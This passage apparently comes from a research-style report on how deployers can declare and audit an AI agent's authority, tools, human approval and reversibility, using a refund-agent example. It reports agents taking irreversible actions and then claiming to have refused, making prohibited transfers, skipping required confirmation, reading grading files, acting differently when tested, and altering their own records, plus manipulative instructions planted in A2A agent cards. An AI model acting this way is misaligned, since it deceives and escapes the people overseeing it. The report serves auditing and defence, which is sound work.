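| Open-world: the tool deals with outside parties or systems | True | False | False | True | True |

If a server leaves out the hints, the client should assume that the tool can change things, may be destructive, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. These cautious defaults protect users from lazy developers, who gain nothing by leaving the hints blank. But many servers provide no hints, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

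The table also shows that the label "destructive" is a poor guide to whether an action can be undone. Cancelling an order is destructive, but staff can restore the order within 24 hours. Paying a refund and sending an email only add something, so neither counts as destructive, although both are harder to undo. A March 2026 post on an unofficial Model Context Protocol blog suggested a separate hint for reversibility, which would distinguish moving a file to the trash from deleting it permanently.

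A server can also give false hints, such as labeling a tool read-only when it deletes the user's files. The protocol therefore requires clients to distrust annotations unless they come from a trusted server, but most clients trust any server the user has installed. The maintainers also report that no client shows annotations in its approval prompts, so people approve tool calls without seeing even the limited information in the hints.

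### Two drafts with fields for authority

Two drafts submitted to the IETF in 2026 go further than MCP or A2A, but both are individual proposals that the IETF has not endorsed. Anyone can submit a draft, and it lapses after six months unless its author renews it.

*Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026) builds on OAuth, a widely used system in which software receives a token that grants limited access to a service. Under the proposal, an agent's token would list its permitted actions, the constraints on each one, and the actions that need human approval. In one example, a research agent may make up to 50 web searches an hour and write draft articles, but a person must approve publication or any payment. The token covers authority, tool access and approval points, but has no field for whether an action can be reversed.

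The draft lets a token state that a payment needs approval, but leaves the approval process to other software. The limits can also be looser than they look, because they apply to each token separately. The sample token lasts an hour, so an agent that received a new one every hour could make 24,000 requests in a day under a limit of 1,000 a day. A deployer who copied that limit into a declaration would mislead its readers. This version of the draft was due to expire on 6 August 2026.

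The later draft, *Agent Passport System (APS)* (Pidlisnyi, 2026), does cover reversibility. It proposes a signed record of the authority that a person or organisation gives an agent. The record has seven compulsory parts, including permitted actions, spending limits, time limits and a limit on how irreversible the agent's actions may be. A record missing any part is invalid, so nobody can interpret a blank as permission. The sample record allows $50 per action and $100 in total. If the agent passes work to other agents, they cannot receive wider authority than it has, and their spending counts towards the same $100.

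The reversibility ceiling can be set to tentative, compensable or irreversible. Unclassified actions count as irreversible. The refund agent sends emails, so a single record for all its work would have to be set to "irreversible", and readers would learn nothing from that about its refunds or cancellations. The shop could avoid this by issuing a separate record for each tool.

Pidlisnyi's seven parts do not include human approval, so a deployer who wanted all four entries would have to combine the two proposals. Both proposals are meant for the services that handle an agent's requests. A payment company could check the shop's limits before sending money, but the customer waiting for the money would not see them. This version expires on 19 January 2027.

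### Reasons the standards bodies give

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) have explained in more detail than most standards bodies why they are reluctant to add annotations. Their post offers questions for judging any new proposal, beginning with what a client would do differently if it had the information. Each existing hint affects at least one decision, such as whether to skip a confirmation or retry a failed call. A reversibility hint would pass this test, since a client could ask the user before any action that can't be undone. An autonomy level would fail it, because MCP annotations describe tools, while autonomy is a property of the agent that calls them. The maintainers are right to keep autonomy levels out of MCP, but their reason does not apply to a declaration about the agent itself.

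They also ask whether a hint is useful if the client cannot trust it, a problem that Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised when the protocol's designers first discussed annotations. This is a strong objection to reassuring hints, because a malicious server could describe a dangerous tool as read-only. But a server's operator has little to gain from falsely warning that an action is irreversible, so a client can act on the warning without trusting the server. The same is true of declarations. Customers can usually believe a shop that admits nobody reviews its small refunds, but they would want evidence if it promised that staff review every one.

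The maintainers also ask whether a proposal is a hint or a contract. If a statement is only valuable when it is true, they think it belongs in software that enforces it. The refund agent's 100-euro limit clearly belongs there. Enforcement makes a declared limit more reliable, but it does not tell anyone what the limit is. The payment software would hold a 150-euro refund even if the shop had not published the rule, and the customer would still want to know why the money had not arrived.

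Finally, the maintainers ask whether a custom field would be enough. MCP already lets developers attach their own data to a tool, and the maintainers suggest trying out ideas there before proposing a standard. If the shop ran both the server and the client, it could use a custom field to record the 24-hour window for restoring a cancelled order. However, other companies' clients would not recognise the field, so it would not inform outsiders.

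NIST's initiative is meant to support industry-led standards, so the lack of a federal format in its announcement is unsurprising. Whether this approach works for the public depends on who takes part. The April 2026 charter of a Model Context Protocol group on annotations names four initial members, from GitHub, OpenAI, Cloudflare and Microsoft. These companies know what developers need, but none of them represents a shop's customers. By contrast, Singapore's consumer regulator is among the agencies that IMDA thanks for supporting its framework, which recommends telling people what an agent may decide. This is only one case, but it would make sense for standards to reflect the needs of whoever helps write them.

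### Other likely reasons

The standards bodies have not given the following reasons themselves, but each could explain part of the gap.

The lack of an agreed autonomy scale makes it hard to standardize a field for the level. But it is a poor reason to leave out the rest of the declaration, because none of the four entries needs a scale. Terms such as "up to 100 euros" and "within 24 hours" mean the same to everyone.

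A better explanation is that the deployer chooses the relevant settings. Under the AI Act, the instructions come from the developer, who cannot know that a particular shop will choose a limit of 100 euros. SPDX has the same problem because it describes software that many customers may set up differently. This is a good reason not to make developers write the whole declaration, but a standard can still address deployers, as IMDA's framework does. A developer could state what the product can do and leave the deployer to add the limits.

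Many of the general standards also predate the wide use of agents and were written with organisations or models in mind. That probably explains much of why ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework stop short. It explains less about IEEE 7001, which was written specifically for autonomous systems in 2021 and still concentrates on explanations. It may have been written with robots and vehicles in mind, where people often know roughly what the machine is allowed to do but want to know why it did something.

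For the newer protocols, slow procedure is the least convincing of these reasons. MCP has had annotations since March 2025. By April 2026, according to the group's charter, there were six proposals to change them, and the group itself could only make recommendations. Yet in July the project released what Model Context Protocol (2026) calls its largest revision since launch, with major changes to how servers scale and how they authorise users. That revision keeps annotations optional and still requires clients to distrust them by default. The maintainers can evidently change the protocol quickly when they agree on what it needs, but their users want opposite things from annotations. Many developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as a nuisance, while companies want more detailed labels.

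An ISO standard often takes about three years, so a standard for agent declarations that began in 2026 might not appear until 2029. IMDA can publish guidance much faster because its guidance is voluntary. The agency released version 1.5 of its framework on 20 May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it 16 days later.

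## Checking a declaration before deployment

Before the refund agent handles a real claim, someone can check its declaration in several ways. Reading the settings might take an afternoon, while testing whether the agent really waits for staff on every refund above 100 euros could take weeks. It makes sense to start with the quick checks, since they can expose a false entry before anyone runs the longer tests. They also show which limits exist only in the agent's instructions, and those limits need large-scale testing.

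### Reading the code and configuration

*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to score an agent's autonomy from its source code without running the agent. Working with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, the researchers scored each of five attributes at one of three levels. Three researchers then rated ten applications built on AutoGen. The last column gives their agreement as Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

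| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools | Can run any code | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limited internet, memory and computing power | A container that protects the host machine | Open access to the internet and the machine | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | Flexible but finite | No set end | 0.67 |
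| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs | 0.47 |

Much of this is quick to check because AutoGen has a setting for it. To find out how often an agent consults people, a reviewer can search for one parameter, which can be set to "always", "terminate" or "never". Seven of the ten applications got the highest autonomy score for how often they consult people, and eight got it for actions.

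The raters agreed least about actions, which is a problem because tool access is one of the four entries in a declaration. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers can add their own tools or bring in other frameworks, so AutoGen's settings do not show everything an application can do.

Even a clear setting can mislead. An AutoGen agent set to "always" may carry on after a delay if its developer has configured an automatic reply, so a reviewer who saw only that setting would not know that silence counts as consent. An application can also have one agent that talks to the user while several others work without human input.

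For a single deployment, the configuration matters more than the code. The refund agent's tool table lists the system that enforces each limit, so a reviewer knows to check the permissions on the payment key, the approval threshold in the payment software, and the gateway's counters for order and daily totals. The reviewer might find that the key can do more than create refunds, or that someone has raised the threshold to 200 euros. But the reviewer cannot tell from the settings whether the agent cancels orders only when customers ask, because that rule exists only in its instructions. Feng and colleagues likewise consider code inspection a useful preliminary check, but one that cannot capture how an agent and its user interact.

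### Comparing what tools say with what they do

A reviewer who reads a tool list usually relies on the tools' own descriptions. The agent also chooses tools by their descriptions and cannot see the code behind them. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often those descriptions are wrong.

The researchers collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers written in Python. Of these, 2,170 tools had no description. For each of the other 17,030, their program gathered the description and the code that the tool runs, including helper functions up to three calls deep. It then used two prompts to have a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge whether the description and code were consistent and, separately, whether they were inconsistent. If the answers conflicted, the program used a third prompt to have the model weigh the reasons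 given for each.

The program flagged 1,907 tools, or 11.2% of those with descriptions and 9.9% of the whole sample. About 35% of the servers had at least one flagged tool. The most common fault, in 35.4% of cases, was a description that included something the code did not do. Another 24.8% of cases involved undeclared side effects, such as changing files or sending data to an outside service.

One of the tools places orders on a trading exchange. According to its description, the user must explicitly approve each order, but the code submits orders without requesting approval. A deployer who copied that description into a declaration would, in good faith, publish a false statement about user approval.

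To estimate the error rate, the researchers checked 400 results by hand. Of 200 tools that the program had flagged as inconsistent, 8 were consistent, and of 200 that it had passed, 5 were inconsistent. They calculate from this that the program finds 97% of inconsistent tools. But half the tools in the sample were flagged, while in the full set the program passed about eight tools for each one it flagged, so the sample underrepresents the inconsistent tools it missed. If the same error rates apply throughout, about 2,200 tools are inconsistent, or 13% of those with descriptions, and the program found about 83% of them. This estimate is rough because it depends on only five misses.

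When the model was asked only whether a tool's description and code were consistent, it found 47% of the inconsistent tools in the hand-checked sample. When asked whether they were inconsistent, it found all of them, but about a fifth of the tools it flagged were consistent. Human reviewers may also miss more problems when they try to confirm that a declaration is right, so an auditor should probably look for ways in which it is wrong.

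The faults were also concentrated, with 60% of the cases coming from just 183 servers that each had three or more inconsistent tools. A deployer who finds one bad description should therefore check the server's other tools more carefully.

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) presents a way to find undeclared effects by comparing what a tool declares with what it does when it runs. The method uses four kinds of evidence, each harder to obtain than the last: the tool's description, a trace of its requests to the operating system, its effects in a trial run with simulated external services, and its source code. The paper tests the method on 16 tools, eight of which are malicious versions of the other eight with unchanged descriptions.

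With descriptions alone, a set of written security rules classified half the tools correctly, no better than chance. Accuracy rose to 81% with the operating-system traces and 88% with the trial runs. It fell back to 81% when the researchers added source code, because the rules then rejected two harmless tools that had powerful functions. With only 16 tools, each verdict changes accuracy by about six percentage points, so the exact figures mean little. The improvement from descriptions to observed behaviour is more convincing. However, even at 88% accuracy, the rules restricted all eight harmless tools, which was a considerable burden on honest developers.

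The shop could run its own trial by connecting the agent's tools to test copies of the order, payment and mail systems, using each tool, and listing everything that changed. If the trial showed that cancelling an order immediately puts the goods back on sale, the description "cancels an order" would be accurate, but the 24-hour window in the reversibility entry would be false. But a trial finds only the effects it triggers. If the goods go back on sale only when the customer paid with a gift card, testers will miss the problem unless they cancel an order paid for that way.

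### What signatures and attestation prove

These checks lose their value if someone later alters the declaration or the agent. A digital signature on the declaration lets a reader confirm who issued it and that nobody has changed it since. Signing an A2A agent card is optional, so, as *Law at the Speed of AI* points out, this assurance exists only for signed cards.

In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) searched 36.1 million internet domains for A2A cards and found 310 valid ones. Two reviewers read them all and eventually classed 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card's marketing text included an instruction for other agents to recommend its product first. The publisher could have signed that card correctly, but the signature would have proved only that the instruction came from the publisher.

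The researchers therefore built a validator that uses a language model to look for manipulation in a card's text. The best model caught 97.0% of the manipulations the researchers had inserted into real cards, and wrongly flagged one of 60 untouched cards. On a separate set of invented cards, detection rates for nine models ranged from 25.8% to 92.3%. Because the validator checks only the text, it could miss a false statement that reads normally, such as "Staff decide refunds above 100 euros". Guirao Aguilera and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not check how an agent behaves once it is running.

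Attestation provides evidence that a particular version and configuration of an agent is the one running. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) proposes a design in which an organisation records an agent's approved model and tools, and a hash of its system prompt. The system prompt is the agent's standing instructions, and a hash is a short code that changes if anyone edits them. Each request from the agent carries a signed report of what it is currently running, and the organisation that receives the request compares this report with the approved record. A courier could use this to refuse a cancellation from the shop's agent if somebody had rewritten the agent's instructions since approval.

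In a simulation, Nguyen and Husain secretly swapped an agent's model for another. Without attestation, the swap succeeded every time because the replacement did the job normally. With attestation, the software caught every swap and every change to the system prompt. Without it, attacks that changed the system prompt failed only 27% of the time, when the model happened to refuse the altered instructions. Attestation made no difference to attacks that hid instructions in the data an agent reads, because an approved agent is still as easy to trick as it was when it was approved.

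A receiving organisation also has to trust the computer that hosts the agent, because that computer produces the report. The report may be false if the computer's operator is dishonest or an attacker controls the machine. *VET Your Agent* (2025) proposes a way to authenticate an agent's output without trusting the host, but presents this as a first step.

In the shop's case, the report covers the model, the tools and the system prompt, but not the 100-euro rule, which is a setting in the payment software. An administrator could delete the rule and the report would still match. To support the declaration, the shop would need to measure that setting too.

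Even a perfect match shows only that the running agent is the one somebody approved, possibly without checking it. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) suggests using four verification levels to label how much checking was done before approval. The proposal concerns skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent.

| Level | What someone has done | When a person must approve irreversible actions |
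|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing, although the skill may carry a valid signature | Every time |
| Declared | An authorised signer has examined the skill and vouches that its effects stay within its stated permissions | Only outside those permissions |
| Tested | The skill has also passed trials with agents told to cause damage | Only outside those permissions, and the software stops the session if it finds an unexplained change |
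| Formal | A computer has checked a proof that the skill stays within its permissions | As for "tested" |

Metere describes the formal level as aspirational, so in practice only the other three are available. A declaration could label each entry with its level. The shop might mark its refund limit "tested" and its rules for email "declared", so that customers don't assume everything in a signed record has been tested.

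A skill can reach the "tested" level only if every change the trial causes matches a log entry for an approved and completed action, and every such entry matches a change. This catches refunds that nobody approved and logged refunds that the agent never paid. But the check compares only the type of action and its target, so a trial would pass even if staff approved a refund of 150 euros and the agent paid the same customer 400. Metere acknowledges this gap, and anyone testing a payment agent would have to add the amount to the comparison.

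### Autonomy certificates and assisted evaluation

Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would involve an outside body in the checking. To get one, a developer would give that body a private working copy of the agent and a document called an autonomy case, which has to prove that the agent acts at the stated autonomy level and no higher. The document sets out the objectives the agent must meet, the arguments and evidence that it meets them, and the conditions under which they hold. It is modelled on the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting.

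The outside body, which might be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, would then run its own private tests. If the results matched the autonomy case, it would issue the certificate. Otherwise the developer would have to revise the agent or the case. The certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, so a developer who added a tool would have to renew it. Minor changes might get a quicker review, which would need to be very quick for developers who edit their agent's instructions every week.

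To work out which level an agent has, Feng and colleagues suggest an assisted evaluation, in which a person or another AI stands by to help:

1. The evaluator sets a pass mark and runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches the pass mark, it is L5.
2. If it falls short, the evaluator runs the tasks again, and the helper may now approve or reject what the agent proposes. An agent that passes with this much help is L4.
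3. If it still falls short, the helper also offers advice and preferences, as a consultant would at L3. Further rounds add more help until the agent passes.
4. The evaluator reads the record of the help given in the successful round and assigns the level that fits it.

An agent could need five rounds, so the evaluator may start at the level they expect and work up or down from there.

Suppose an evaluator ran the refund agent on 1,000 typical claims and scored them together. Even if the agent judged every claim correctly, it could complete only 920 alone, because the payment software would hold the other 80. The same agent would be L5 with a pass mark of 90% but L4 with a pass mark of 95%, because it would then need staff approvals to pass. The evaluator could avoid this by scoring large and small claims separately, but would have to know in advance that claim size mattered.

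A more basic problem is that the evaluation measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, while the shop's declaration says that the agent stops at certain points. An agent might misjudge photographs of damaged goods so often that it passes only when staff advise it. The evaluation would place it at L3, which suggests that it consults people, but in use it might never consult anyone and simply pay the wrong claims. This result sits oddly with Feng and colleagues' argument that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. Their evaluation could still help a developer decide how much supervision an agent should have, but it is weak evidence for an approval entry.

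### Testing whether the agent stops

A more direct test is to give the agent cases in which it should stop and count how often it goes ahead. *AgentAbstain* (2026) is a benchmark that does this with pairs of tasks. Testers at the shop could do the same by submitting a claim for 99 euros and an otherwise identical one for 101. An agent that referred every claim to staff would fail the test, because it should handle the 99-euro claim itself.

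Some of the benchmark's tasks look harmless until the agent has started work. The shop's equivalent would be a 60-euro claim on an order for which the agent has already refunded 70 euros. The new claim is below the limit, but the total is not, and the agent has to look up the earlier refund to know that.

Testers should count the payments an agent makes and ignore what it says about them. *AgentAbstain* found that some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) tested two older models on scenarios involving prohibited transfers. One of them, Llama 3.1 70B, never gave advice that broke the policy, so an auditor who only interviewed it about the rules would have found no problem. But when it had tools, it attempted or made a prohibited transfer in 85% of the ambiguous scenarios.

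Ordinary success scores can hide violations as well. *Concordat* (2026) compared two versions of a customer-service agent that had to get a clear "yes" before changing a booking. The standard version could use its booking tools at any time, while the restricted version mostly received them only after the customer agreed. When an impatient customer told the agent to stop asking and get on with it, the standard version created a booking the customer had never requested. The restricted version made no unconfirmed changes in any run.

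Even so, the standard version passed 13 runs that the restricted version failed. In 11 of them, the restricted version kept asking for a "yes" and eventually handed the customer to a person, while the standard version broke the rule and made the change. The benchmark scored the violation as a success. A buyer who chose an agent by that score would be selecting partly for a tendency to skip confirmation.

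Some fields have little evidence about whether agents stop when they should. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026) looks at agents that analyse satellite images during disasters. To get more autonomy, such an agent would have to show that it succeeds consistently over repeated attempts and declines questions it cannot answer. No benchmark in the field reported both, so the paper concludes that current evidence supports only assistive roles (L1 and L2 on Feng and colleagues' scale).

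### How many test cases are enough

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes raising the number of test scenarios and the pass mark as an agent's autonomy level increases, but leaves engineers to choose the numbers. A short calculation gives the number of cases needed to test a claim such as "staff decide every refund above 100 euros".

Suppose the agent skips approval in a fraction *p* of over-limit refunds, and each case is independent of the others. The chance that it makes no mistakes in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, a clean run would be so unlikely that testers can rule out a failure rate of *p* with 95% confidence. The boundary is where

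(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3. After *n* cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*.

Metere's trials show the same pattern. The paper gives a 95% interval for the success rate that starts at 98.1% for 200 runs without an error and at 99.9% for 5,400. The formula puts the highest plausible failure rates at 1.5% and 0.06%. Metere's intervals are slightly wider because the paper uses a more cautious method.

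The refund agent receives about 80 over-limit claims a day. To show that it skips approval on fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them, the shop needs about 3,000 claims in a row without a skipped approval, which would take about 37 days.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Days of traffic | Unapproved refunds a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 4 | 292 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 37 | 29 |
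| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 375 | 3 |

One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the shop would need roughly 4,700 cases, or 59 days, to support the same claim. The shop cannot discard the failure and restart the count unless it has changed the agent.

The shop can replay old claims in a test copy of its systems instead of waiting for new ones, and 3,000 cases might take a few hours. It can also run the agent alongside staff for 37 days, with the agent only making recommendations and staff making every decision. The second method is slower, but it uses current claims from real customers.

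Either way, the calculation depends on assumptions that are easy to break. For example, the cases may not be independent. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents queues of ten items in which the seventh was off limits. In one version, the seventh item was a refund above the approval limit that no manager had approved. Correctly handling a similar-looking but legitimate item earlier in the queue could lead an agent to release the forbidden one. If the shop tested 3,000 claims in 300 sessions of ten, and the agent handled the claims in each session either all correctly or all incorrectly, the shop would have only 300 independent trials. The bound would then be 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000.

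Hostile customers are a bigger problem. The formula is valid only if the test cases resemble later claims, but a fraudster who finds wording that gets past the agent will use it again and tell others. The agent could fail on one in 10,000 ordinary claims and on nearly every claim that uses that wording. Resistance to attack also varies widely between models. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, attacks that hid instructions in data always succeeded against two of the models and failed 93% of the time against another. The shop needs separate tests in which people try to defeat the agent, though a clean result shows only that those people did not succeed.

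An agent may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Invented names, round amounts and a payment system that never fails could all reveal the test. If the agent is more careful then, 3,000 clean cases show only how it behaves in tests, and another 30,000 would not help because they would share the same bias. Replaying real claims removes some of the clues, but testers cannot be sure they have removed them all, which is one reason to keep checking after release.

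Finally, the count applies to only one version of the agent. A new model or a rewritten prompt may change when the agent stops, so the earlier cases no longer support the claim. A shop that revised its agent's instructions every month would never complete a 37-day trial of any one version.

The shop can avoid most of this testing for its refund limit because the payment software enforces the limit. A tester can look up the setting and then try the cases most likely to expose a mistake, such as a refund of exactly 100 euros, one of 100.01, several small refunds on the same order, and a request made with a different key. That might take 20 cases. The shop would still need thousands of cases to support the statement that its agent cancels orders only when customers ask, unless it changed the order system to require a customer's confirmation.

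## Checking a declaration against the agent in use

Testing before release covers one version of an agent with one set of settings. The version, the settings and the habits of the people who work with the agent can all change soon after release. Someone has to keep comparing the declaration with the agent customers are using, and decide when the declaration needs rewriting.

### How a true declaration becomes false

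New tools are the simplest reason a declaration stops matching the agent. Suppose an engineer connects the refund agent to the courier's booking system so that it can arrange returns. The agent now has a fifth operation, but the declaration still lists four. If the courier later adds a way to redirect parcels, the agent may gain a sixth without anyone at the shop changing anything.

Changing the model does not affect the limits that software enforces, but the shop would have to retest whether the agent cancels orders only when customers ask.

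A supplier can also change an agent's default settings. Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on 14 August 2026, according to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026). A company's declaration that its developers approve every command the agent runs could have become false that day without the company changing anything.

Approvals can become a formality without any change to the software. When staff stop reading claims before approving, the agent's autonomy rises while its authority stays the same.

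### What Anthropic found in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows how large the difference between settings and practice can be. The study used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public developer interface (API), along with data from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude label the calls instead of reading them all themselves.

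In the sample, 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

These averages are reassuring, but the true values could be higher or lower. When the researchers checked a selection of labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, a transcript may contain a person's message only because the agent is moderating it. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. But a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see them.

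The sample also covers only one provider, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. Agents that make many calls per task count more heavily than those that make few. Some of the actions were probably simulated, and Anthropic cannot tell whether a trade that Claude orders reaches a market.

An average over many customers is a poor guide to one deployment. Anthropic cites emailing a customer as an example of an irreversible action. If the refund agent handles a typical claim with three calls, one each to read the order, pay the refund and email the customer, a third of its calls are irreversible by that standard, compared with the average of 0.8%.

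People also appeared to be less involved in harder work, taking part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may assign more of the complex tasks.

The Claude Code data support the second explanation. Experienced users turn on full automatic approval more often (in over 40% of sessions by their 750th, up from about 20%), and they also interrupt the agent more often (in about 9% of turns, up from 5%). A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops.

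Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence of careful watching. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The approval figures are probably out of date, since Anthropic collected the data before it introduced auto mode.

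The longest turns also grew between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45 at the 99.9th percentile, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The growth was steady across Anthropic's model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Claude also affects the result by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic concludes that an agent's autonomy in practice depends on the model, the user and the product together, so tests before release cannot fully establish it.

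A single declared autonomy level may not fit everyone who uses the same model in the same product. On Feng and colleagues' scale, a new user who approves each command is an approver (L4), while an experienced user who lets the agent run and occasionally steps in is closer to an observer (L5). The new user may be working like the experienced one within months.

A deployer that declares the highest level its settings allow could also publish a dated measurement of how much autonomy the agent uses in practice, such as "In November, staff decided 2,400 of 30,000 claims and overruled the agent on 120 of them." The date lets readers see how old the information is, which they can't tell from "L4" alone.

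### Whether people really approve

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a deployer should have to show before anyone believes a claim of human approval. The working draft, sponsored by the nonprofit MLCommons, proposes a profile for each deployment of an agent at a financial institution. The profile states how autonomous the agent is, where it operates, what it may and may not do, and which controls contain it.

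The draft has five autonomy tiers, from T0 to T4. At T2, a person approves every material action and sees exactly what it will affect. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. An agent qualifies as T2 only if its approval log shows that people take time over their decisions and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If the log shows people accepting everything by reflex, the agent is T3, even if its settings require approval.

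The shop should measure the delay from when staff open a claim to when they decide it. If the clock started when the claim arrived, one that waited two hours in a queue and then got eight seconds of attention would look carefully considered. The edit rate would measure how often staff change a proposal, for example by paying 120 euros instead of 150, and the rejection rate would measure how often they refuse one.

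Low edit and rejection rates could mean that staff are careless or that the agent is usually right. To find out which, the deployer can plant proposals it knows to be wrong and count how many the reviewers catch, while software blocks any they approve. The shop might plant two a day, such as a proposal to approve a claim for a broken vase when the photograph shows a different vase. If staff caught 54 of the 60 planted over 30 days, the catch rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 80% to 95%. If they caught only 20, the shop could no longer honestly present their approval as a check on the agent.

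A deployer can inflate its score by planting obvious errors, so someone outside the team should choose them. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet established which delays or rejection rates should count as real review. They also say it is an open question whether catching planted errors predicts how people respond to unusual cases in real work. Staff need protection too, since a manager could use the results to punish individuals for a workload the manager set.

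The evidence about approvals has to come from the logs of the agent in use, because nobody can gather it in a test copy of the shop's systems. This is true even at the draft's highest assurance level, which requires an independent assessor to run the tests.

### Comparing each entry with a record

Logs can also test the other entries, if the right party writes them. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that a claim about an agent can be checked only if it names the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The verdict is "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". Configuration files cannot settle a claim about past actions, because they show only what an agent could do.

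In the paper's invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For each email with an attachment, the firm's policy requires a recorded approval that names the recipient and the file. In March, the agent sends a document to a press address after someone clicks "confirm" in its chat window. The mail gateway recorded the delivery, but the separate server that issues approvals has no approval on record for that email. If the server's log is complete, this email contradicts the firm's claim for the whole month.

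Supporting a claim is much harder than contradicting it. Suppose the refund agent's own log lists 80 approved refunds for one day. The log would look identical if the agent had also paid an 81st without approval and left it out. A digital signature protects the entries in the log but cannot reveal a missing one. In an experiment that Zhao cites, a tamper-evident log kept by the agent's own software exposed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside it exposed all 28. Agents also sometimes interfere with their own records. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026), the OpenAI report's findings include models deleting or altering records of their actions.

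The shop already has outside records for most of its declaration, because other companies' systems or separate software carry out the agent's actions:

| Entry | What to compare it with | Who or what writes the record | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority: no more than 100 euros per order without staff | Every refund, added up by order and matched to approvals | The payment company | Whether the customer deserved the refund |
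| Tool access: four operations | The permissions on each account and key, and the calls made with them | The order, payment and mail systems | Anything the agent does through an account the shop has forgotten |
| Approval: staff decide larger refunds | The time and amount of each approval, and the results of planted errors | The payment software and whoever plants the errors | What the approver understood |
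| Reversibility: staff can restore a cancelled order within 24 hours | Requests to restore orders, and how many succeeded in time | The order system | How staff would cope with hundreds at once |
| Instruction: cancel only if the customer asks | A sample of cancellations, read beside the customers' messages | The order and claims systems | Violations too rare to appear in the sample |

Each comparison should run in both directions. If a refund appears in the payment company's record but not in the agent's log, the log is incomplete or something else is using the key. If a refund appears only in the log, a customer may still be waiting for the money.

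Agents that can run code are harder to check because they have no fixed set of operations. An agent's own log may contain a single line for a script, with no mention of the files the script reads or the websites it contacts. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) runs the agent in an isolated environment and records its activity at the operating-system level, including every program it starts.

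They tried this on 77 tasks with three models, running each task three times. Even where all three runs passed the task's tests, the agent did things unrelated to the task in 18% of cases and read the files used for grading in 7%. A buyer who looked only at the results would have missed both. In a separate test, simple rules applied to the recordings detected four of five categories of attack and raised no false alarms in 50 runs. All the experiments used one agent program, OpenAI's Codex, so the rates may differ with other agent programs.

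### Software that checks every call

A log reveals a violation only after it happens, but software placed between the agent and its tools can check each call against the declaration before the call takes effect. In *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026) built and tested such a system, C-Trace. Its policy file, which resembles the shop's tool table, gives each tool a purpose and lists the data needed for that purpose. C-Trace checks every call and message against four rules drawn from EU data-protection law, blocks or edits those that break a rule, and logs its decision.

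- The agent may process data for a purpose such as marketing only after the customer has consented.
- It may not use data for a purpose that the policy does not list.
- It may not pass a tool more personal data than the purpose requires.
- It may not disclose a customer's details after the customer has asked for their erasure.

Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace on four agents, including a shopping assistant that can issue refunds, running 400 attack conversations against each. All four agents used GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, and were set up to carry out requests without refusing. Without C-Trace, the agents often broke the rules, and every attempt to make the shopping assistant send marketing without consent succeeded.

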